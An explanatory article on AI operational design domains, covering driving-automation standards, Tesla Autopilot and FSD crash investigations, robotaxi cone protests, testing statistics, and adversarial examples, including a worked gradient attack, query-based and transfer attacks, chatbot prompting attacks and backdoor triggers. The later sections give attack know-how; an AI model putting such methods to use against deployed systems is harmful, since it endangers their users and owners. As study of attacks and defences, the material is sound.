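# Adversarial attacks at the edge of an AI system's operational design domain

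## What an operational design domain is and what counts as its edge

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the makers of an AI system intend it to work. For a driving system, those conditions include the type of road, the weather, the speed and the time of day. For a chatbot or an image classifier, they might include the kind of user, the permitted tasks or the kind of picture. Engineers write the domain down so that testers, regulators, insurers and users know when they can rely on the system. The makers promise acceptable behaviour inside the domain and only a fallback outside it, in which the system hands over to a person, stops safely or refuses to answer.

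An attacker can target such a system at the limits of its domain as well as in ordinary operation. The attacker may bring the system into conditions its makers excluded and keep the fallback from starting, or may look for conditions the makers included by mistake. Users with no ill intent reach the same conditions through accident or impatience. How much a well-written domain definition can help prevent these failures depends on what it specifies and how closely the system's real abilities match it.

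### How engineers write a domain down

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. The standard definition is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, first issued J3016 in 2014 with the term "driving mode", which the committee later dropped as imprecise because it left out many relevant conditions. The April 2021 edition is still current, although ISO, the international standards organisation, has marked its technically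 equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 5 system has no ODD limits and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. Features at Levels 1 to 4 all have ODD limits, and the level alone conveys little about them. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because their domain is a simple, enclosed track. A Level 3 feature that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder technical task, despite its lower level.

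Under SAE International's standard, a feature has a single ODD made up of many variables, and it works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion at the same time. A short lapse need not count as an exit, so even the written edge is not a sharp line. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 highway feature requires clearly visible lane lines, but it drives on across a short stretch of faded ones by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. It prompts the driver to take over only when the lines stay obscured for longer. The limits generally follow what the technology can do, but according to a footnote, manufacturers may also set them for business reasons such as revenue potential. The written edge is therefore weak evidence of where a system begins to fail.

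J3016 gives little guidance on how to write a full ODD. BSI, the British national standards body, published the first taxonomy for that purpose, PAS 1883 (BSI, 2020). It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503 (BSI, 2025).

ISO 34503 divides an operational design domain into scenery (whatever stays in a fixed place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light, airborne particles and data connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each category divides further. The drivable area, for example, has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface. Naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so a developer who lists "rainfall" claims that the car can cope with a downpour. If the car can handle only light rain, which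 ISO puts at less than 2.5 mm per hour, the developer should specify that. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that the developer does not explicitly exclude.

Below is a small ODD for a Level 3 motorway feature. The rain limit and the two speeds come from ISO's illustrations, and the rest is invented.

- Scenery: motorways closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with visible lane markings; no roadworks, no toll plazas.
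- Environment: day or night; rainfall under 2.5 mm per hour; no snow; visibility of at least 200 m.
- Dynamic elements: other motor vehicles, moving or queuing; own speed up to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.

ISO 34503 covers only road vehicles, but its form carries over to software that never meets a road. A customer-service chatbot for an online furniture shop might have this domain:

- Users: customers who have logged in and who write in English or French.
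- Tasks: order status, delivery dates, returns within 30 days, questions about products in the current catalogue.
- Information: the order database and the published returns policy.
- Outside the domain: medical, legal and financial advice; reports of injury; refunds above €100; every other subject.

Many chatbots already have something like this in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such instructions as a natural-language account of what the application uses the model for.

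The chatbot's limits are harder to check than the car's. An instrument can measure rainfall, and the driver has no influence over it. Whether a message counts as "a question about products" is open to interpretation, and the user chooses how to word it.

### Declared, learned, reliable, accepted

The declared domain is one of four sets that people easily confuse. It contains the inputs and situations that the written ODD includes. The training data is the finite set of examples the model learned from. The reliable region contains the inputs and situations in which the system actually behaves acceptably, and nobody ever knows it completely. The accepted region contains the inputs on which the system acts without refusing, handing over or stopping. Some systems have a domain monitor, which checks during operation whether conditions lie within the domain and largely determines the accepted region.

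ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions a vehicle will meet where its operator deploys it. According to the standard, no ODD covers all of these conditions in practice.

A system's reliability within a domain depends on how often each kind of input occurs, as Wiesbrock (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. The domain, pictures of cats and dogs, is the same each time. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set must match the frequencies of the real environment as well as cover all of it, because a neural network will always make some errors, and engineers cannot fix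 them by finding and correcting a faulty line of code.

An attacker who wants errors has no reason to send the classifier a representative sample. They will send only dogs that it misclassifies, so its accuracy on those inputs will be zero.

Suppose that only rainfall and time of day vary for the motorway feature, whose ODD covers rain under 2.5 mm per hour at all hours. Suppose also that its training recordings come mostly from dry days, with some from wet days, very few from wet nights, and a handful from storms outside the ODD. The data then covers part of the ODD thinly and also includes conditions beyond it. In this example, the feature drives acceptably in rain of up to 2.0 mm per hour by day and 1.5 mm at night. Its rain sensor reads low in daylight, so a handover begins only at 3.0 mm. At night, headlight glare makes the sensor read high, and the handover begins at 1.0 mm.

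| Rain (mm per hour) | Declared | Reliable | Accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, under 2.0 | yes | yes | yes | works as promised |
| Day, 2.0 to 2.5 | yes | no | yes | declared but unreliable |
| Day, 2.5 to 3.0 | no | no | yes | accepted though undeclared and unreliable |
| Day, above 3.0 | no | no | no | correct handover |
| Night, under 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | works as promised |
| Night, 1.0 to 1.5 | yes | yes | no | declared but needlessly refused |
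| Night, 1.5 to 2.5 | yes | no | no | falls short of its specification, but hands over |
| Night, above 2.5 | no | no | no | correct handover |

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, of which the table lists six. The other two are undeclared conditions in which the system would have worked reliably, such as driving in a country that the manufacturer left out for business reasons. These do little harm whether or not the system accepts them. If D is the declared domain, R the reliable region and A the accepted region, the troublesome sets are (D ∩ A) \ R, A \ (D ∪ R) and (D ∩ R) \ A.

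Conditions that are declared but unreliable are the most awkward for the maker, because the driver has followed every instruction and a monitor that compares the weather with the written limits detects no violation. Where the system accepts conditions that are both undeclared and unreliable, the ODD was written correctly but its enforcement failed. Needless refusal can also be dangerous, though it seems the mildest of the three, because a sudden handover on a wet night carries its own risk. An attacker may want to cause such a refusal. Vassilev and colleagues list "availability breakdown", the deliberate disruption of other people's access to a system, among the main goals of attackers.

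This division is only an aid to explanation. Reliability is a matter of degree, so the size of the reliable region depends on the error rate someone will tolerate. The region's border is also unlikely to be a clean threshold such as 2.0 mm. The system may be unreliable in small pockets far inside the declared domain, and a single attack can take it through more than one kind of problem.

### Edges, corners and forgotten variables

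Aviation engineers have developed more precise terms for where an input lies. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a machine-learning component that an aircraft uses during take-off. The component's domain has two parameters, airspeed from Mach 0 to 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

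Nominal data lie in the interior of the domain and are correct. An edge case has exactly one parameter at a permitted extreme, such as Mach 0.1 at 0 feet for the model. A corner case has several parameters at their extremes at once, such as Mach 0.4 at 0 feet. The written definition requires "at least one" extreme parameter, which would include edge cases, but the worked examples all have two. Some corner cases cannot occur. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, for example, would need a runway at an altitude where none exists. Kaakai and colleagues count these infeasible corner cases as outliers, their term for data outside the domain. All these labels depend on the layer of the system. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component around it.

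Inputs in the other two categories look ordinary but are abnormal. An inlier results from a data error, as when a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 and the model responds as if the aircraft were low. A novelty lies within the domain only because the designers left out a variable. For example, the take-off domain omits air temperature, so in warmer air than the training flights had, the model can receive an ordinary airspeed and give a response that suits different conditions. Monitoring may never catch a novelty because, Kaakai and colleagues reason, designers who could detect the difference during flight would have made it a parameter in the first place. The remaining options are to choose the parameters carefully at the design stage and to watch for outputs outside their normal range in operation.

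The specified domain can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the system may operate at speeds up to Mach 0.5 while the specification stops short of that. This gap arises without an attacker when an airline flies a type of aircraft that the specification did not provide for.

Kaakai and colleagues write about safety and treat inliers and novelties as accidents, but an attacker can exploit both. An attacker who can falsify a sensor reading can produce inliers deliberately. Changing a variable that the ODD does not mention is another option, since the system stays within its declared domain. For example, ISO lets developers decide whether to specify the quality of road signs, so a stop sign with a few stickers on it may be within the declared domain.

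Combinations of ordinary values between the extremes pose another difficulty, which none of these names captures. A domain with ten parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum, has 20 edges and 1,024 corners, and a tester can try all of them in simulation. Dividing each parameter's range into ten bands and discarding the lowest and highest still leaves 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, combinations of ordinary values. A million recorded scenes would cover fewer than one in a thousand of these combinations, even if no two scenes fell into the same one. A wet road, a low sun, a pale lorry and a gentle bend are each common, but a car may still be the first of its fleet to meet all four together.

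In the aviation scheme, such a point counts as nominal, and alarms for extreme values, which serve mainly for edge and corner cases, will not go off. Most of the billion combinations probably do no harm, because a good model generalises from one to its neighbours. But testing alone cannot establish that for all of them, and an attacker needs to find only one combination where the model fails.

Rare combinations are one source of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the model trained. Vassilev and colleagues define the term by origin, as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. Both definitions compare inputs with the training data rather than the written ODD. The motorway feature's ODD includes wet nights, but they are close to out-of-distribution because the recordings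 contain so few. Storms like those in its training set are outside the ODD but not out-of-distribution.

### Attackers, curious users and careless ones

The glossary of the 2025 NIST catalogue (AI 100-2) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Evasion attacks use such inputs and, unlike poisoning attacks, don't interfere with the model's training. Research on evasion goes back at least to 2004, when two groups showed they could defeat the simple classifiers in spam filters.

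It is simpler to count as adversarial any input that someone chose in order to make a model err than to require that the input be modified. "Modified" fits the best-known case, a photograph altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, but it fits less well when someone photographs a hundred road signs and submits the one that the model misreads. Choosing such an input need not involve mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring.

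A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's glossary has no entry for the term, but the catalogue sorts attacks along the same lines. The goals it lists are disrupting service, causing wrong outputs, stealing private information and, for generative systems, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's use. Capabilities range from sending queries to altering documents that the model will later read. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers. For the furniture shop, a threat model might describe an attacker who wants a refund above the limit, has a customer account, can send any number of messages and has never seen the system prompt.

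A claim that a system "resists attack" means little without such a statement. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers in their developers' own tests but were broken by stronger ones soon after publication.

Their catalogue leaves out failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. An ODD has to account for those too, and for people who are not quite adversaries. SAE International describes driver monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse and abuse, which it says include over-reliance through complacency. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is not attacking the system, but under the standard's definitions they must still take over when the system issues a request to intervene.

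A chatbot user's role does not reveal their intent, because in what Vassilev and colleagues call a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. Three customers might ask the furniture chatbot for help with a school essay for different reasons. One needs the help and happens to have the chat open, another is curious whether a shop's assistant will do it, and the third wants an improper refund and is testing how firmly the chatbot keeps to its subject. Their messages may be identical, and a filter that examines one message at a time would then treat them alike.

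After a refusal, the customer with the essay gives up and goes elsewhere. The curious one rephrases the request a few times and may post the version that worked. The one seeking a fraudulent refund records which wordings get through and builds the next attempt on them. Error rates from ordinary traffic give the shop a fair idea of how its chatbot will treat the customer with the essay, but to learn how it will treat the would-be fraudster, the shop has to hire testers who search for failures just as persistently.

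## How users and attackers push a deployed system past its limits

The best-documented cases of people using an AI system outside its operational design domain involve Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the vehicle ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system in SAE International's scheme, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when necessary. The drivers in these cases, who were not attacking anything, relied on the system too much or looked away, and several died.

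### Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Its report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) compares four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Tesla's Autopilot was active. Tesla had told owners that the system was for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. City streets, sharp bends and weather with poor visibility were outside its operational design domain.

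A driver could nevertheless switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings. The software capped the car's speed at 5 mph over the limit on roads without a central divider and at 90 mph on roads with one. It could therefore detect one of the stated conditions, but it used that information to set the speed cap rather than to prevent drivers from switching Autopilot on.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The emergency braking did not activate, the driver did not react, and the car passed under the trailer, killing him. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing lorry at Delray Beach, Florida. The car was travelling at 68 mph on a highway that more than 34 roads and driveways joined within five miles. Both roads had cross-traffic, which put the journeys clearly outside the system's stated operating conditions. The NTSB blamed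 the lorry drivers for failing to give way and the Tesla drivers for inattention. At Delray Beach, it also listed Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate.

The March 2018 crash at Mountain View, California, is harder to classify as inside or outside the domain. The car was on a large divided highway, but the markings were faded where an exit lane split off to the left. Tesla told drivers in an on-screen notice not to use the steering function where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", so the markings were outside the domain while the other conditions were within it. About six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered into the paved wedge between the two lanes. Two seconds later it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph, and the car hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver, who was probably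 playing a game on his phone, died. The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car steered left. Human drivers had trouble there too, with vehicles striking the same cushion at least five times in three years.

In the fourth crash, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla was following another vehicle on an interstate when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. The type of road was within the system's domain, so a rule against use on unsuitable roads would not have prevented the crash. The system was unreliable in conditions that its declared domain included.

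After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards that limit each system to the conditions it was designed for. Five other makers replied by describing the steps they were taking. Tesla did not formally answer the recommendation, but it told investigators that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on both divided and undivided roads.

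This reply conflicts with SAE International's standard, under which Level 2 features do have a limited domain, but it has some merit. An attentive driver can make up for a weak system, and banning the system on undivided roads would also prevent many journeys that would have gone well. But Tesla's position relies on the driver to monitor whether the car is within its domain. The NTSB cites research going back to the 1990s which found that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it works reliably for long periods. In all four crashes, the driver had stopped supervising.

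Autopilot measured attention mainly by the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. Using the indicator or any steering-wheel button also counted as engagement and restarted the timer. At the time of the Mountain View crash, drivers could keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes in some motorway conditions. The driver in that crash received no warning in the last 15 minutes of his journey, although his hands left the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. Tesla later made the alerts quicker and updated the vision software, but still let drivers choose which roads to use Autopilot on.

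### The recall and what it changed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, took longer to find fault with the design. It closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" rule, which meant drivers who ignored the alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the journey. NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after crashes had accumulated, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*.

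NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a staff review of 956 crashes. The staff set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no bearing on the crash. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. In another 145, the car lost grip, for example on wet roads. In 111, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the steering function while the cruise control stayed on.

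For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement even though they were not paying attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver checks with a permissive system.

NHTSA sorted these crashes by what happened to the car, so the number that took place outside the stated conditions cannot be determined from its totals. Some certainly did, including a fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, seven years after Williston, in which a Model Y on a rural highway with cross-traffic hit a turning lorry. The totals also cannot be used to work out a crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives automatic data only from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices,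 and airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes that the US police record. Still, NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. It had updated almost 99% of them by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy. Under one, drivers could still engage Autopilot away from highways, but the car would check their attention more strictly as it approached traffic controls. Other parts enlarged the alerts, increased monitoring just after activation and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The last part was a simpler way of switching the system on, meant to reduce confusion about which functions were active.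 This change was optional, and drivers could reverse it even while the car was moving.

The recall therefore stopped short of what the NTSB had recommended in 2017. Tesla made the system supervise drivers more closely outside the domain, but it did not stop them from using Autopilot there. In April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists "usage in environments the system is not designed for" among the concerns. By May it had counted 20 crashes of cars with the new software. That count alone does not show whether the remedy helped, because the agency was still asking Tesla for the mileage to compare it with. Better evidence comes from a test at NHTSA's research centre, which found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered.

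### When the driver cannot tell that the limit has passed

More recent investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets. Despite its name, it too is a Level 2 system. It relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver. In October 2024 the regulator began investigating crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage.

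NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA is considering whether six more crashes are related.

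Tesla's earlier argument is weak here, because a driver who can see that a road has junctions still cannot see how much of the road a camera has lost in low sun. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. Low sun was enough to push the system past its limits, without anyone misusing it.

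A separate investigation, begun in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) puts the number of cars under investigation at about 2.88 million. Since FSD is meant for streets with traffic lights, these violations seem to be more failures inside the declared domain. According to Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene, but many of the drivers involved reported that the cars gave no warning before behaving erratically. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported the latest US deaths in November and questioned how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal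 records.

### Written limits and enforced ones

A limit in a manual defines the declared domain, but it changes the accepted region only if the system enforces it. The clearest example of an enforced limit is a geofence, a boundary on a digital map beyond which a vehicle will not operate. A robotaxi passenger cannot get the vehicle to cross that boundary by promising to pay attention.

The limits described so far lie at various points between those two.

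| Kind of limit | Example | How a system ends up beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Written only | Autopilot's "no cross-traffic" condition | The driver switches it on |
| Tied to the driver's attention | Stricter checks near traffic controls after the recall | The driver passes the check |
| Measured by the system's own sensors | FSD's detection of poor visibility | The sensors miss the change |
| Tied to position | A robotaxi's geofence | The position or the map is wrong |

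The NTSB pointed out in 2020 that Level 2 systems could already determine a car's location and the class of road it was on. Tesla could therefore have used a map to enforce the condition about cross-traffic, at least roughly. Visibility is harder to check, because a system that has only cameras must use them to determine whether they are working. Conditions that prevent it from detecting a lorry may also prevent it from detecting that its view is obscured.

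Makers can also loosen an enforced limit after sale. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of customers in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it monitors drivers' attention more reliably when they wear hats or sunglasses, and less strictly when they choose one of the faster driving styles. Anyone who assessed the previous version would have to repeat the assessment for this one.

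### Traffic cones and dead ends

Enforcement also creates a vulnerability, because people can stop a system by making it detect a problem that isn't there. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars belonging to Waymo and Cruise, then the city's two robotaxi operators. A car with a cone on its bonnet stayed where it was, with its hazard lights flashing, until somebody removed the cone. The group was protesting against a planned expansion of both services, and it posted videos inviting others to copy the method. California's regulator approved the expansion the following month. Waymo called the protest vandalism and threatened to involve the police.

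The cars were on permitted streets in permitted weather, but the protesters had changed the state of the vehicles themselves by putting cones on their bonnets. An ODD written around roads, weather and traffic can easily leave out the vehicle's state. The fallback worked as designed, since a car with an unexplained object in front of its sensors probably should not drive off, but this was the result the protesters wanted. They did not need to know anything about the software. An engineer who made the cars ignore cones on the bonnet would have to be sure that they did not also ignore a person there.

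In another prank, in July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at the same time, and nobody got in. By his account, the cars left after about ten minutes and charged each person a small fee, and Waymo eventually stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning. The requests broke no condition that a single car could have checked, since each came from an existing customer, for a permitted street, on an ordinary evening. The conditions didn't account for how many other cars were heading to the same place. In the terms that Vassilev and colleagues use, this was a small availability breakdown, and Waymo responded by changing an enforced limit on where it offered rides. It had done the same on a larger scale in June 2025, when it withdrew service from the area of protests in Los Angeles where people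 had set fire to several of its cars, although arson doesn't exploit a weakness in a model.

Security engineers usually begin with the attack surface, the points where an attacker can enter a system or extract data from it. The National Academies report *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, adds that an adversary can bypass these points by altering the environment that the system's sensors observe. For example, someone can cheaply alter a self-driving car's surroundings with a traffic cone.

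Such interference calls for different remedies than driver inattention does. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 incidents to distinguish malicious misuse and attacks from failures of the AI and failures of human oversight. She argues that security measures may reduce misuse and attacks, while testing and performance standards can reduce AI failures but don't remove the limits of human oversight. She acknowledges that real cases often mix these categories. At Mountain View, both the steering and the human supervision failed. Hoffmann uses "misuse" only for people who intend harm, whereas US vehicle regulators also apply it to a driver who knows the rules and picks up a phone anyway.

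### Why a clean test record does not stop someone who is searching

Suppose the maker of a driving system tests it in 3,000 situations, drawn at random from ordinary use, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The maker can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for n trials without a failure the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

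The bound is valid only for situations drawn in the same way as the test. Suppose the system always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 100,000 of those in ordinary use. The test will miss it about 97% of the time. The maker's claim is still true, since the failure rate in ordinary use is 0.001%, a hundredth of the bound. But a person who creates that situation on purpose can make the system fail every time.

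If a new group of users makes no situation more than K times as common as it was in the test, their failure rate can be at most K times the original one. When K is 10, the 0.1% bound rises to 1%. When K is 1,000, it rises to 100% and no longer rules anything out. Someone who repeats a single rare input can easily make it more than 1,000 times as common as it was in the test.

With enough attempts, people can trigger rare failures without any skill. Suppose a system fails in one of every 10,000 unusual situations. A test of 3,000 such situations would have a 74% chance of finding no failures, but a million would produce about 100. Large systems reach such numbers quickly. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number of paying FSD customers at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). If each customer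 met one unusual situation, the same hypothetical rate would produce about 170 failures.

A system's maker may tolerate 100 failures in a million, but an attacker needs only one repeatable failure. At that rate, about 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Once someone has found a repeatable one, the original rate no longer matters. The first person to immobilise a robotaxi with a cone may have had to experiment, but anyone who watched a video of it could do it on the first try. Some failures are harder to reuse, because one that depends on a particular angle of the sun and a particular lorry may never recur, and a chatbot may answer the same message differently the second time.

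The figure of 30,000 attempts assumes blind guessing, so it overstates how many a methodical attacker needs. A person who notices that a car hesitates at one odd object will try a similar one next, and algorithms can automate this by using each response to choose the next input.

Testers can search for attacks too. The National Academies recommend tests that mimic an adversary's actions throughout a system's life, from development to retraining, with attack teams whose findings are used in training and later tests. They do not expect this to find everything. For backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data, they consider it intractable to test every possible trigger, so they also suggest monitoring the system's performance in operation and staging attacks to check that the monitor detects them. The results of such a search need to be reported differently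 from a failure rate. A statement such as "Ten skilled people tried for a month and found two ways in" describes how much effort an attack took, but gives little indication of what an eleventh person would find with more time or a better idea.

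## Small changes to inputs that stay inside the declared conditions

An attacker can calculate a change to an image classifier's input that is too small for a person to notice. The weather, the road and the objects in the picture stay the same, so the input still meets the written ODD.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition of a norm-bounded adversarial example. Adding a change δ to an image x produces such an example if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label and the size of δ, measured by a mathematical norm, is no more than a chosen limit ε. The most common norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship", each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The customary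 limit there is 8/255, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can rise or fall by at most 8.

### Calculating the change

The attacker looks for the permitted δ that maximises the classifier's loss. Training reduces this loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) writes the quantity to be maximised as L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the classifier and y the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each input value. The simplest attack moves every value once, by the full ε, in that direction.

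Suppose a toy classifier takes four pixels as input, with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results and outputs "stop sign" if the total is positive. An image of a stop sign with pixels 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 1.2 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.1 gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The score falls to −0.3, and the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign".

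Random guessing would have succeeded one time in eight, because two of the 16 ways of moving every pixel up or down by 0.1 bring the score below zero. With more pixels, guessing stops working and the calculated step has a larger effect. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and again gives the clean image a score of 0.5. A calculated step of 8/255 per input lowers the score by 0.96, to −0.46. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the small effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.017.

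A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step may not find an input that causes an error. Attackers therefore take several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and bringing any value that has passed the limit back to it. This method is called projected gradient descent.

### Attacks through queries and substitutes

Calculating the gradient directly requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker can estimate it from the model's answers. If the toy classifier returns its score, raising the first pixel by 0.01 takes the score from 0.50 to 0.52, so the pixel's weight must be 2. Five queries reveal all four weights, and 3,073 would do the same for the larger classifier. Estimating the gradient is harder for neural networks because their response to each pixel varies with the rest of the image. One practical method, Square Attack, makes random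 changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that reduce the model's confidence in the right answer.

OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, states that an attacker who knows nothing about the model usually needs thousands of queries. An attacker with full knowledge of the model needs roughly a tenth as many. The owner can limit how often each user may query the model; at one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about a week. The owner can also hide the confidence scores, but an attacker can still make small changes to the input and watch for the label to flip.

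Neither measure stops a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then presents it to the target. The attacker does not need to query the target first. The attack works when the two models make similar mistakes, which the attacker may have no way of knowing beforehand.

### How well the best classifiers resist

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both in their original form and under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still labeled correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist.

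RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, is 0.0%. The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings. Its makers used adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images. They attacked the training images during training and taught the model to label the altered versions correctly.

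Some figures on the leaderboard fell when evaluators adapted the attack or added others. The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% once they adapted the attack to the entry's extra component. A much weaker defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under further attacks, including 30 restarts of Square Attack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a newer and higher figure, 76.63%, for a model that contains random elements. They used a version of AutoAttack for such models and caution against comparing the result directly with the leaderboard.

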